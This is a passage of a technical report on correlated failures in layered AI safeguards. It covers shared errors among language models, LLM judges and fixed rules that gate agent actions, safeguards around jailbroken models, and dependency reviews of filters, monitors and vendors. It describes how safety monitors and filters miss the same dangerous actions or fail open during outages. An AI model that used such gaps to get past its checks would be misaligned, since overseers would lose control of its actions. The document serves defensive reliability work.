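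Chen compared this figure with predictions based on how often pairs of models are wrong together. A standard statistical model using the average correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. A version that used a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%.

The predictions can be wrong because the error rates for pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one test, all three miss the first question, and each also misses one that the other two get right. In another test, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. Each model has the same error rate in both tests, and each pair has the same number of joint errors. But all three models fail together on one question in the first test and on none in the second. A customer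 who needs to know how often all its models fail together has to count those cases directly.

Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The work is a preprint by a single author. Any errors in the answer key would look like problems that every model got wrong, so a few such errors could explain part of the gap between 5.2% and the predictions. The finding is more credible because it recurred in programming, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

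The format of the questions also affects how often models appear to fail together. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right. When he removed the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With many models and only a few options, some model will usually pick the right one, even by guessing. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide joint failures that would appear in ordinary use. However, Chen used a panel of five AI models to grade the written answers, and the graders could have shared some mistakes.

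Even if one model has the right answer, the customer may not be able to tell which. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so agreement between them was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

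Shared mistakes probably don't explain all of that gap. In a simple vote, two weak models can also outvote a strong one. Chen tested 455 groups of three models, and voting scored an average of 2 percentage points below the group's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points below on a harder one. When he chose models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. A second vendor's model may therefore be a useful check if it is about as accurate as the first.

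### Fixed rules and model-based judges

Some companies use gates to check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. A gate may be a list of fixed rules or another language model that judges each action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared the two kinds using 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. The correct verdict was to block 560 of them.

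Two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1.1% of actions, but they missed the same 29, or 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges missed the same seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected with independent errors.

Using judges from different vendors helped little. Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. A fully independent pair scores 2, and a pair that overlaps completely scores about 1:

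| Pair | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges from the same vendor | 1.22–1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a judge from the first vendor | 1.34–1.44 |
| A DeepSeek judge and a judge from another vendor | 1.26–1.34 |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 |

The GPT-5.5 pairs score slightly higher, but nobody recorded which version of that model produced the verdicts, or when. Where the records are complete, Yang finds no advantage from using a second vendor.

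The rules probably scored better because they match text patterns without using a language model, so they tend to fail on different cases than language models do. But they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing, which they were not written to cover. Some of the other actions had also been used to improve the rules, so the miss rate on new actions may be higher than the overall 13.4%.

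Yang then added a package of rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the package caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught what the new rules caught. A vendor's accuracy figure for a single filter is therefore a poor guide to what that filter would add to an existing set.

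The results also depend on how uncertain cases are counted. GPT-5.5 requested human review of 47 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The second figure applies to a customer with no reviewer on duty, unless its system blocks actions that are awaiting review.

Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the rules and judges are independent, because there were too few joint misses. Even if a pair had missed none of the 560 actions together, its true joint miss rate could have been as high as about 0.5%. The problem gets worse as the required failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates must be extremely low.

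### A shared base model or a hard input

Two vendors' filters might miss the same requests because both vendors adapted the same base model, or because the requests are hard for any model. A correlation between the filters' errors cannot show which explanation is right.

The earlier pair of filters shows why. Each missed 10% of requests and both missed 3.25%, because the same fifth of requests was hard for both. Suppose instead that no request is harder than another, but both filters use the same base model, which makes them both miss the same 2.7% of requests. If each filter also independently misses 7.5% of the remaining requests, each again misses 10% of all requests and both miss 3.25%.

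The two cases need different remedies. Suppose the customer adds a third filter that uses another base model and also misses 10% of requests. If the blind spot was the problem, about 0.3% of requests will get past all three filters. If the requests that are hard for the first two filters are also hard for the third, about 1.3% will. In that case, the customer would do better with a different kind of check, such as fixed rules or a human reviewer.

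*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. In a separate set of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The correlation was therefore higher when models shared a provider, but most of it remained when they did not.

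Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate the two causes directly. They placed seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna-7B and recorded which of 100 harmful requests still produced a harmful answer. After excluding one safeguard that blocked almost everything, they found an average correlation of 0.585 across the 15 pairs formed by the other six.

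To measure difficulty, the researchers checked how often each request produced a harmful answer with no safeguard present. Holding difficulty constant reduced the correlation to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, difficulty accounted for only 34%.

The 71% figure may not apply to more effective safeguards. Five of the six safeguards did not measurably reduce the number of harmful answers, so their failures were largely those of the unprotected model. Any two safeguards that do almost nothing will appear strongly correlated, whatever their design. Alotaibi and Ahmed also reworded the requests separately for each safeguard, so the correlation shows that both failed on the same requests, though not necessarily on the same wording.

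In a test of the six safeguards together, 57% of the requests still produced harmful answers, compared with the 47% predicted by combining their separate results. Safeguards that change the request or the model's instructions can affect later ones.

Yang's estimate of the effect of difficulty is less precise. Difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he scores requests for review and which other checks he uses to decide that a case is hard. If those checks are language models, the measure may reflect shared training as well as difficulty. The rules avoid that problem, but different cases are hard for them, so they poorly measure what is hard for a judge.

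It may not be possible, even in principle, to fully separate mistakes caused by shared training from mistakes caused by the difficulty of a request. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that different vendors often train their models on overlapping public text. They may also build on the same base model or train one model on the outputs of another. A request could therefore be hard for every current model because the public text contains few examples like it, even though a person would find it easy.

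A customer can at least ask each vendor which base model it uses, and record which one actually answers. In Yang's study, 50 of one judge's 112 batches ran on a different version from the one he had requested. But even a complete record of base models won't show which requests are hard for all of them.

### Whether alignment techniques share failure conditions

The same concern applies to the training meant to make a model safe. Developers increasingly combine several alignment techniques, hoping that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that whether this protects against failure depends on how much the techniques have in common.

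Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques include training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. One condition is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which might cause several techniques that work on weaker systems to fail. Another is that developers may refuse to use a technique because of its drawbacks, such as lower performance. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the conditions affect several techniques, though the techniques also differ noticeably in which conditions affect them.

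Dung and Mai's argument is theoretical, and they did not measure any failures. They count a condition as a threat to a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques can therefore share a condition without both failing when it occurs, just as a request that is hard for two filters to catch may get past only one of them. They also set aside monitoring and safety evaluations, which might still catch a problem that training had failed to prevent. The comparison is most useful for choosing which combinations to test, and it does not estimate the probability that all the techniques would fail together.

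## How a configuration-level single-failure review works

Most of the hidden dependencies described so far came to light because something failed. A configuration-level single-failure review looks for them beforehand, in eight steps:

1. State each function and each safeguard.
2. Write down which components people claim are independent.
3. List what each of those components needs in the configuration now running.
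4. Follow those needs downward to whatever they need in turn.
5. Find the elements that appear on both sides of a claim.
6. Remove each element once, on paper.
7. Record what remains, and whether each lost safeguard fails open or closed.
8. Confirm the important findings by test.

Engineers of ships, industrial controls and road vehicles already do most of this under other names.

### Ships that hold position with thrusters

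A dynamically positioned ship uses computer-controlled thrusters instead of an anchor to stay in one place. It may be drilling a well or supporting divers, so drifting can be dangerous. The International Maritime Organization's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) divide these ships into three classes. A class 1 ship may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 ship must hold position after a fault in any active component, such as a generator or switchboard. A class 3 ship must also hold position after a fire or flood that disables everything in one compartment. For classes 2 and 3, a single mistaken action by an operator counts as a fault if it is reasonably probable.

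Designers usually split the generators and thrusters into groups so that the ship can hold position if one group fails. A single fault can then stop every group only if it can reach them all. The Marine Technology Society's *Addressing C³EI² to Eliminate Single Point Failures* (2021), an industry guide, describes two main ways this can happen. One is through a cross-connection, a physical link between groups, such as a cable that lets one group's power supply back up another's. The other is through a common point, such as a network that serves both groups.

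People often add cross-connections to make a ship more reliable. On one drilling rig, a manual switch could join two independent power supplies for the controls. A fault in the switch cut off both supplies and blacked out the rig. On a construction vessel, diodes and fuses linked two supplies for the switchboard controls. When one fuse failed, both main switchboards ran from a single supply with no alarm.

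Under the guide, reviewers check whether the ship could survive losing all the equipment that a fault at each common point might affect. They assume the worst, so they don't have to predict how the fault would spread, and they compare that loss with the worst failure the designers allowed for.

The effect of a single failure can depend on settings as well as equipment. In one of the guide's diagrams, every generator and thruster has two power supplies, each behind a circuit breaker. The crew can separate the two groups completely by opening the right breakers, but if they leave every breaker closed, a fault anywhere causes a voltage dip everywhere. The equipment is the same in both cases, so an equipment list would not show the difference.

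The guide lists 25 incidents, which show how these failures happen but not how common they are or how many a review would have prevented. *Review of methods for demonstrating redundancy in dynamic positioning systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concluded that the industry's approach was right in principle but had several weaknesses in practice. ABS, a society that certifies ships, has included the Marine Technology Society's guidelines on cross-connections in its own guide since March 2021 (ABS, 2024).

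### Industrial controls and road vehicles

IEC 61508 is an international safety standard for electronic control systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety* explains that, under this standard, systems that designers treat as independent must not share a power supply whose failure could make them all fail dangerously.

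The rule therefore allows some sharing, depending on what the systems do without power. Suppose two systems can each close a valve to stop a dangerous reaction. If a spring closes the valve whenever the power fails, losing a shared supply stops production but does no harm. If the valve needs power to close, losing the supply disables both systems when the plant may need them. Engineers call the first design "de-energise to trip" and the second "energise to trip". They correspond roughly to a filter that fails closed and one that fails open.

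Analog Devices suggests monitoring a shared supply instead of duplicating it. The company sells monitoring chips, so it has an interest in recommending this, but the standard does allow designers to claim that monitoring detects up to 60% or up to 99% of the supply's dangerous failures, depending on the technique.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls for a dependent-failure analysis wherever a design relies on two elements being independent. It distinguishes independence from "freedom from interference", which means only that a failure in one element cannot cascade into another. Independence also requires that no common cause can disable both. Better retry settings in a gateway, for example, help prevent cascading failures but not common-cause failures.

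The vehicle standard also suggests where to look for connections, including shared resources, shared information and components of the same type. Shared information is easy to overlook in software. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, two versions of its traffic software failed because both read the same faulty file.

### A worked deployment

Suppose a company runs an assistant behind gateway G, which sends each request to model A or model B. Filter C or filter D must check every answer, and the company considers either one sufficient. Monitor M watches for faults and alerts staff through pager P.

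A diagram of these seven components shows three single points of failure. Losing G stops all answers, and losing either M or P stops all alerts. A and B can replace each other, and so can C and D.

The diagram leaves out what the components need:

| Component | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Gateway G | Identity service I, name service N, and either A or B |
| Model A | Cloud X |
| Model B | Site Z |
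| Filter C | Model A, which it uses to judge answers |
| Filter D | Cloud X, where it runs |
| Monitor M | Identity service I, cloud X, and pager P to deliver alerts |

The first step is to list the system's functions, including its safeguards. The company's three functions are to answer requests, check every answer and alert staff to faults. Finland's nuclear regulator similarly starts from functions. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Safety concept evaluation with failure tolerance analysis* (2025), the failure analyses that Finland has required since 2013 cover the functions of the whole plant instead of individual systems.

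The next step is to list the claims of independence. The company relies on A and B being independent of each other, C and D being independent of each other, and M being independent of the things it watches. The company may never have written down the last claim, because M isn't a backup for anything.

Listing the needs is usually the hardest part. NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* notes that a reviewer can see the wires and pipes that connect older equipment, but connections between digital systems are less obvious. The company can find many of these connections in its own settings, credentials and network records, but it needs its vendors' help to find the rest.

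The reviewer then compares the needs on each side of a claim:

| Claim | Needs on one side | Needs on the other | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent | X | Z | Nothing found so far |
| C and D are independent | A, X | X | X |
| M is independent of what it watches | I, X, P | I, N, A, B, C, D, X, Z | I, X |

For the claim about C and D, the reviewer can stop at X, because losing X disables both. For A and B, the reviewer has to keep looking below X and Z, because the two sites might share a network link or a power supply.

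Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, compare this kind of search with one that starts from the components. Starting from functions helps people concentrate on the important failures, but may miss some. Going through every component is complete, although only for the components on the list. The review uses both, since it now removes every element in turn, whether or not that element appeared in a comparison:

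| Element removed | Answers | Filters left | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | None | Nothing to check | Working |
| A | From B | D | Working |
| B or Z | From A | C and D | Working |
| C | From A or B | D | Working |
| D | From A or B | C | Working |
| M or P | From A or B | C and D | None |
| I | None, once credentials expire | Nothing to check | None, once credentials expire |
| N | None, once saved addresses expire | Nothing to check | Working |
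| X | From B, if the gateway fails open | None | None |

The configuration adds three single points of failure to the diagram's three: I, N and X.

Losing X is the most serious failure. B still works, but C has lost the model it uses, D has lost its computers and M has stopped. If staff have set the gateway to fail open, users get unchecked answers from B and nobody receives an alert. If it fails closed, the whole service stops even though B is healthy, so the company is paying for a second model that cannot help when the first model's cloud fails.

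Losing either I or N stops the assistant, but losing I is worse because it also stops the monitor, M. Staff may then first hear about the outage from a user. If only N fails, M still alerts them within minutes.

Removing A also disables filter C, which needs A, although the diagram doesn't show this dependency. Only filter D is left. Users see no failure, but the assistant no longer has a spare filter.

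### Finding combinations with cut sets

Removing elements one at a time finds single points of failure, but not pairs that cause a failure only when both are removed. The 11 elements in this deployment form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. A deployment with 100 elements would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to check by hand.

A cut set is a set of elements whose joint failure defeats a function, and a single point of failure is a cut set of size one. Instead of trying every combination, an analyst can work backwards from the loss of the function. Take the checking of answers, which fails only if both filters are unavailable. C is unavailable if C itself, A or X fails. D is unavailable if D itself or X fails. Choosing one cause for each filter gives six combinations:

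- C and D
- C and X
- A and D
- A and X
- X and D
- X alone, as the cause for both filters

X is enough by itself, so the analyst deletes the three larger combinations that contain it. That leaves {X}, {C, D} and {A, D}. Doing the same for the other functions, with the gateway set to fail open, gives these cut sets:

| Function | From the component diagram | From the configuration |
|---|---|---|
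| Answer requests | {G}, {A, B} | {G}, {I}, {N}, {A, B}, {A, Z}, {B, X}, {X, Z} |
| Check every answer | {C, D} | {X}, {C, D}, {A, D} |
| Alert staff | {M}, {P} | {M}, {P}, {I}, {X} |

If the gateway fails closed, every cut set for checking also stops the answers, so X becomes a single point of failure for both.

The pairs help staff plan maintenance. If they take D out of service, A becomes a single point of failure for checking, because C needs A. Someone with only the diagram would have no reason to avoid updating A and D on the same evening.

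Cut sets also show where the downtime comes from. Suppose A, C and D are each down 1% of the time for their own reasons, X is down 0.1% of the time, and all these failures are independent. Based on the diagram, both filters would be down at the same time for 53 minutes a year. Calculated from the configuration, the figure is about 10.5 hours, and X causes nearly nine of them.

### Testing the important findings

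A result on paper can be wrong in either direction. Filter D might have a copy running elsewhere that nobody listed. The gateway might crash when it loses both filters, whatever its setting.

Few customers can switch off a cloud, but they can simulate its loss by cutting off A and D and stopping M in a test copy of the deployment. The tester then sends a harmless request whose answer the filters should block, and checks whether an answer came back, whether a filter blocked it, and whether an alert reached somebody's phone.

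An element may do the least harm when it fails completely. The Marine Technology Society gives the example of a switchboard that stays as it is when it loses control power. At an intermediate or excessive voltage, the same switchboard may malfunction and still have enough power to open circuit breakers. Similarly, a very slow identity service could do more damage than one that is off, if the gateway keeps waiting for it instead of using saved credentials. Tests of the most important elements should therefore include slow and incorrect responses.

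Ship tests have revealed serious faults. On a diving support vessel, a simulated short circuit in one control panel showed that a real one would cut control power to all the bow thrusters. On a supply vessel, testers flooded the control network with traffic. Both controllers stopped because the network equipment was misconfigured, and the ship drifted off position. Testers should therefore choose a time and place where the failure they fear would do little harm.

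Owners are often reluctant to run such tests because they lack time or worry about damaging equipment. The Marine Technology Society's example of a rating scheme takes this into account by labeling every unresolved cross-connection "high", "higher" or "highest". The most dangerous kinds are rated "highest" until a test shows otherwise. An AI customer could similarly treat a fallback as unavailable until it has passed a test.

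### Choosing a response

The company could separate the elements, change the failure setting, add capacity or accept the risk.

**Separating the elements.** The company can move filter D from cloud X to site Z. B and D then remain if X fails, and A and C remain if Z fails. This removes the single point of failure in checking without adding a vendor. If Z is also down 0.1% of the time, the filters' joint downtime falls from 10.5 hours a year to about two hours. The Marine Technology Society similarly advises shipbuilders to match the supplies of control power to the groups of generators and thrusters.

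Moving D does not help the monitor, which still needs X and I. The company could have M send a signal every minute to a small outside service, which telephones staff if the signal stops. This works like the spring-loaded valve, because losing M is enough to trigger the call. The outside service must not need X, I or P. Staff would also need regular test messages through P, since M could keep sending its signal while the pager was broken.

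Separation can make things worse if there is too little equipment to give each group its own. The Marine Technology Society describes a drillship with six thrusters in three groups but only two battery-backed supplies for their controls. The third group can draw on either supply. Cutting one of those links removes a path by which a fault could stop all six thrusters, but it leaves two groups on one supply. If that supply then fails, which an ordinary broken wire could cause, four thrusters stop. The owner should therefore check that a fault could spread through a link before cutting it. A company with three gateways and two identity services would face the same choice.

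Separation also doesn't remove every common cause of failure. The Marine Technology Society's *Power Plant Common Cause Failures* warns that running a ship's power plant as two independent systems does not give complete protection. Similarly, C and D could run at different sites and still miss the same harmful answers.

**Changing the failure setting.** IMO tells designers to make any connection between redundant systems fail to the safest condition. People may disagree about which condition is safest for an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests an hour, one request in 1,000 would lead to a harmful answer, and the working filters together miss 1% of those. In normal operation, about 88 harmful answers get through each year. If the gateway fails open and X is down for 8.8 hours a year, about nine more get through. If it fails closed, the company prevents those nine but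 loses 8.8 hours of service.

The estimate of nine assumes that people send the same requests during an outage as at other times. An attacker who knew that the filters were off could send harmful requests in much larger numbers. Failing closed also does more harm in some systems than in others. It might be right for an assistant that answers questions from the public but wrong for one that sorts urgent messages in a hospital, unless staff can take over the sorting.

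The setting can vary by task. Ship operators use their most cautious configuration for critical work and allow more flexibility when they know the consequences of losing position and can accept them. Similarly, a gateway could fail closed for medical questions and fail open for spelling corrections.

**Adding capacity.** Losing A or X sends all the traffic to B. If B's contract covers only 60% of peak demand, two requests in five will fail at the busiest time, and retries may add to the load. The review therefore needs to record how much capacity remains after each failure, as well as whether any remains. With two providers, each must be able to carry the full load, so the company has to arrange a total of 200% of peak demand. With three, each needs to carry only half, for a total of 150%.

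IMO's guidelines describe ship software that continuously checks whether the vessel would stay in position after its worst failure. A gateway could similarly compare current traffic with B's limit and warn staff when B could no longer carry the load alone.

**Accepting the risk.** A shared element may be worth keeping. DNV's *Promoting more robust DP power systems with closed bus ties* describes how shipowners can save energy by connecting power systems that they could keep separate, despite concern that a fault might spread between them. In the worked deployment, the company might accept N as a single point of failure because saved addresses cover short outages, M still sends an alert, and no unchecked answers reach users. The Marine Technology Society wants owners to document any cross-connection they keep, along with its precautions and periodic tests. An AI customer should also record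 who accepted the risk and which changes would reopen the decision.

### Whether another vendor helps

Buying a third filter from a new vendor may not be safer than moving an existing one, because each new vendor brings its own software, credentials and suppliers, any of which can fail.

An aircraft-safety course by R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, also titled *Common Cause Failures*, gives an example in which duplication protects against one kind of failure but makes another more likely. Two switches and two relays feed the same actuator, so that either circuit can operate it. But a short circuit anywhere disables the whole system, and the duplicate circuit adds places where a short can occur.

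A backup can also damage the equipment it is meant to protect. One ship in the Marine Technology Society's list had a separate battery-backed supply for each thruster's controls, plus a single backup supply connected to all of them. The backup developed a fault, sent out a much higher voltage and damaged every thruster controller.

The objection applies to some new elements more than others. If the third filter is only an alternative, its outages cannot stop the other two. The danger comes from any new element that all the filters depend on, and from a new filter that acts when it shouldn't. Suppose the company leaves C and D where they are and adds filter E at site Z, with a new router to choose among the three. If E is down 1% of the time and the router 0.1%, checking will be unavailable for about 8.9 hours a year, compared with 10.5 hours before. The router's outages cancel most of the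 benefit of adding E. Moving D reduced the figure to two hours without adding any components.

If any one filter can block an answer, each added filter increases wrongful blocking. When each filter independently blocks 1% of harmless answers, two filters together block about 2% and three block about 3%.

The company can settle the question for a particular purchase by repeating the review on the proposed configuration before signing the contract. The new list of elements should include the router, the new vendor's credentials and anything that vendor rents from X.

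## Obtaining dependency information from vendors

A customer can list what its own components depend on, but it relies on its vendors to tell it what those vendors depend on. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes an application that stores copies of its critical data with two cloud storage companies, A and B. Each keeps the data at several locations with separate network connections, but both buy those connections from the same network company, C. If C suffers a disaster, makes an administrative mistake or gets into a dispute with another network company, the application may lose access to the data at both A and B at once.

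The customer has no contract with C and cannot see the contracts that A and B have with it. Ordinary business confidentiality is therefore enough to hide C, even if nobody intends to mislead the customer. Ford expected the problem to grow as companies repackaged and resold one another's services. He called his paper speculative and this example contrived, but a similar failure had already happened. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) reports that a storm in Dublin disabled a local power source and its backup generator, making both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds there unavailable for many hours.

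### What customers can find out

Customers can already get some information about vendors' dependencies, but most of it stops well above the level of a building or a power supply:

| Source | Physical site | Cloud region | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own settings and network records | Rarely | Usually, for services the customer set up itself | Only the model the customer requested |
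| Vendor's list of subcontractors | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if another company runs it |
| Audit report | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Software bill of materials | No | No | Rarely |
| AI bill of materials | No | Rarely | Yes, if the vendor fills in that field |
| Contract terms | If negotiated | If negotiated | If negotiated |

A customer's network records show which outside addresses its software contacts. If a content delivery network handles the connection, the records usually show only that network's addresses, so the customer cannot see which computers run the model.

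Software that analyses these records may also discard rare connections as noise. Zhai's tool, for example, keeps a connection from one component to another only if it occurs more often than the square root of the number of times the first component was accessed. Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 requests a day and contacts an identity service 24 times a day to renew its credentials. The threshold is 100, so the tool would ignore the identity service, even though losing it would eventually stop every request.

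**Lists of subcontractors.** EU data protection law requires companies that process personal data for a customer to get permission before using subcontractors, and many AI vendors publish a list of theirs. Each entry usually gives a company, its purpose and a country. In the earlier example deployment, filter C sends answers to model A, so A's provider should be on the filter vendor's list if those answers contain personal data. If the vendor instead ran a copy of an open model on its own computers, it would not need to list the model's developer, a landlord or an electricity company, because none of them would process the data.

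In a SOC 2 report, a common type of audit report, an accounting firm assesses a vendor's security controls and, if the vendor chooses, its controls over availability. The report may describe the vendor's data centres and major suppliers, but the vendor can leave a supplier's own controls out of the assessment. The report also covers a past period, so the vendor may have changed data centres or suppliers since then.

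A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. It could show that two gateways contain the same library, but not where either gateway runs. Common formats now have fields for AI models and training data, and these fields could show that two filters use the same base model. Vendors of online services may not provide a bill of materials, because customers never receive the software.

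**Contract terms.** A contract can require a vendor to disclose all three and to give notice before changing them. The wording determines which changes require notice. In the hospital example, a clause about changes to the service might not have covered the filter vendor's move to another region, but a clause about changes of region would have. The vendor also needs similar terms with its own suppliers, or it may learn about their changes too late to give notice. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but small ones often have to accept a vendor's standard contract.

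### An automated search for shared dependencies

Ford later worked with Zhai on INDaaS, a system that collects dependencies and searches them automatically. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, which can examine a single provider's equipment or compare several providers.

The customer first specifies which servers or services are supposed to back each other up. INDaaS then uses existing tools to infer network routes from traffic, identify hardware, and list the packages each program needs. Zhai looked for a systematic way to collect power-supply dependencies with widely available tools but did not find one. INDaaS would therefore have missed Dublin's shared power source unless someone had entered it by hand.

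The next step is to build a fault graph, a diagram of how failures spread upwards to the whole service. At an AND gate, a failure spreads only if everything below the gate fails, whereas at an OR gate any one failure is enough. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, two database servers connect through the same switch and then through either of two routers, and both use the software library libc6. An AND gate joins the two servers, because if one fails the other can still run. Below each server, an OR gate joins its network, hardware and software.

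INDaaS searches this graph for cut sets, which Zhai calls "risk groups". In the example, they include the switch alone, libc6 alone, and the two routers together. Losing the switch cuts off both servers immediately, but a bug in the libc6 library stops both only if something triggers it on both.

If failure probabilities are available, INDaaS can also rank the cut sets by likelihood. In another of Zhai's examples, a system and its backup both depend on an element that fails with probability 0.2. The system also depends on an element that fails with probability 0.1, and the backup on one that fails with probability 0.3. The probability that both systems fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.224, and the shared element alone accounts for 0.2 of that.

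An exact search for cut sets can take too long in a large data centre, so INDaaS also offers a faster method that can miss some of them. It marks each basic element as working or failed at random, checks whether the whole service would fail, and repeats this many times. By Zhai's formula, the expected number of rounds needed to find all the smallest cut sets roughly doubles with each added element. The formula therefore provides little assurance for a large system, and evidence of the method's accuracy has to come from experiments.

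### How well INDaaS performed

Zhai tested INDaaS in three small case studies. The first used the layout of a real data centre to decide where to put two copies of a service. Of 190 possible pairs of racks, only 27 had no unexpected shared dependency, so a random choice would have been safe 14% of the time.

In the second, the researchers built a small cloud with four servers and ran two copies of a storage program on it. The cloud's management software had put both copies on the same server because it chose at random from the least busy equipment. INDaaS found the problem, and the researchers moved one copy.

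The third compared the software packages used by four database programs, each standing in for a different cloud company. Some pairs shared far more packages than others, but the companies were imaginary.

INDaaS was also reasonably fast on artificial networks. With 4,176 devices, the random method found 92% of the minimal cut sets in 90 minutes, while the exact search took more than 17 hours. With 30,528 devices, the random method found about 90% within three hours. The cut sets it missed could still matter, because the percentages don't measure how dangerous they are.

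Zhai described INDaaS as a proof of concept that needed refinement before real use. *Check before You Change* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) still treated it as one of the best available systems but reported no company using it. No evidence of a commercial deployment has appeared since, though a cloud company could use something similar internally without announcing it.

The 2020 paper also explains why INDaaS would be hard to use continuously. An exact audit of 30,528 components took about 35 hours, while Google had reported 58 network updates a week, or about one every three hours. One update could make two copies of a database depend on the same router long before the next audit finished. The paper's newer system, CloudCanary, reuses earlier results and rechecks only the parts an update affects. It audited a service with more than a million components within eight minutes. CloudCanary's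 speed helps a provider check its own equipment, but it doesn't give customers access to the provider's data.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

INDaaS tries to solve that problem by letting providers compare lists without showing them to one another. Each provider encrypts every item on its list, shuffles the list and passes it to the next provider, which does the same. The encryption gives the same result regardless of the order in which the providers apply their keys, so once every list has been through every provider, identical items have identical codes. The providers can then count the matches without being able to read them.

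INDaaS turns the counts into a score called the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that appear on all the lists divided by the number of different items across them. Zhai and colleagues illustrate it with three clouds:

| Cloud | Dependencies |
|---|---|
| A | Internet provider A, power sources A and B |
| B | Internet provider B, power sources A and B |
| C | Internet provider B, power source C |

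A and B share two of four different items, for a score of 0.5. B and C share one of four, for a score of 0.25. A and C share nothing and score 0, so INDaaS would recommend them as the most independent pair.

The calculation is practical for long lists, taking each of three providers about 200 seconds when each list had 100,000 items. But the score gives every item equal weight. If two providers each list 10,000 items and share only a power station that neither can work without, their score is 1/19,999. Two other providers might share thousands of harmless software packages and score much higher. The customer also doesn't learn which items match, so it cannot remove them one at a time in a review or decide how to replace them.

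Matching works only if providers describe the same thing in the same way. Zhai identifies routers by internet address and software by name and version number. Buildings have no equally reliable label, and a landlord and a tenant may use different names for the same data centre. Two slightly different versions of a program would also count as separate items, even if they contained the same bug.

The method assumes that providers list their dependencies honestly, but a provider could appear more independent by leaving some out. Zhai suggests making providers sign and keep the data they used, so that an authorised inspector could check it later. This would deter deliberate omissions, but it wouldn't help with dependencies that the providers did not know about.

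### Grading the independence of an AI auditor

Whoever checks vendors' records may also share dependencies with them, especially if the auditor is an AI system. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Principal:** who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is for self-review. The highest is for an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access.
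- **Substrate:** whether the two AI systems share technical components, including their underlying model, training data for safety, tools, filters and hosting. A human reviewer who repeats a check shares none of these and gets the highest grade for that check.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets the lowest grade. Records produced inside protected hardware, which can prove what software created them, get the highest.

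The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an average would hide a weakness in one of them. An audit by an outside firm with secure records would still get a 0 if the firm's AI auditor had a substrate grade of 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander support the substrate grade with the formula used earlier for providers that share an identity service, replacing the service's downtime with the chance that shared components make every auditor miss a fault. If that chance is 5%, at least 5% of faults will go undetected, no matter how many auditors with the same components the company adds.

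In one calculation, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure was not measured, and it assumes that 90% of the AI auditor's misses come from components it shares with the audited system and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. Yang's two judges from the same vendor missed many of the same dangerous actions, which implies a shared fraction of about 47% under the beta factor model. Their task was different, but the result suggests that 90% may be too pessimistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model also leaves out faults that are hard for every auditor, whatever its substrate grade.

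Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish between whether someone altered a record and what the record covers. In one set of web measurements they discuss, 74 readings stopped at exactly the measuring tool's size limit. A secure signature on such a reading would prove that nobody had changed it, but the rest of the page would still be missing. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what it left out. A vendor's list of subcontractors could include the same information, so customers would know whether it omits landlords or suppliers that do not handle personal data.

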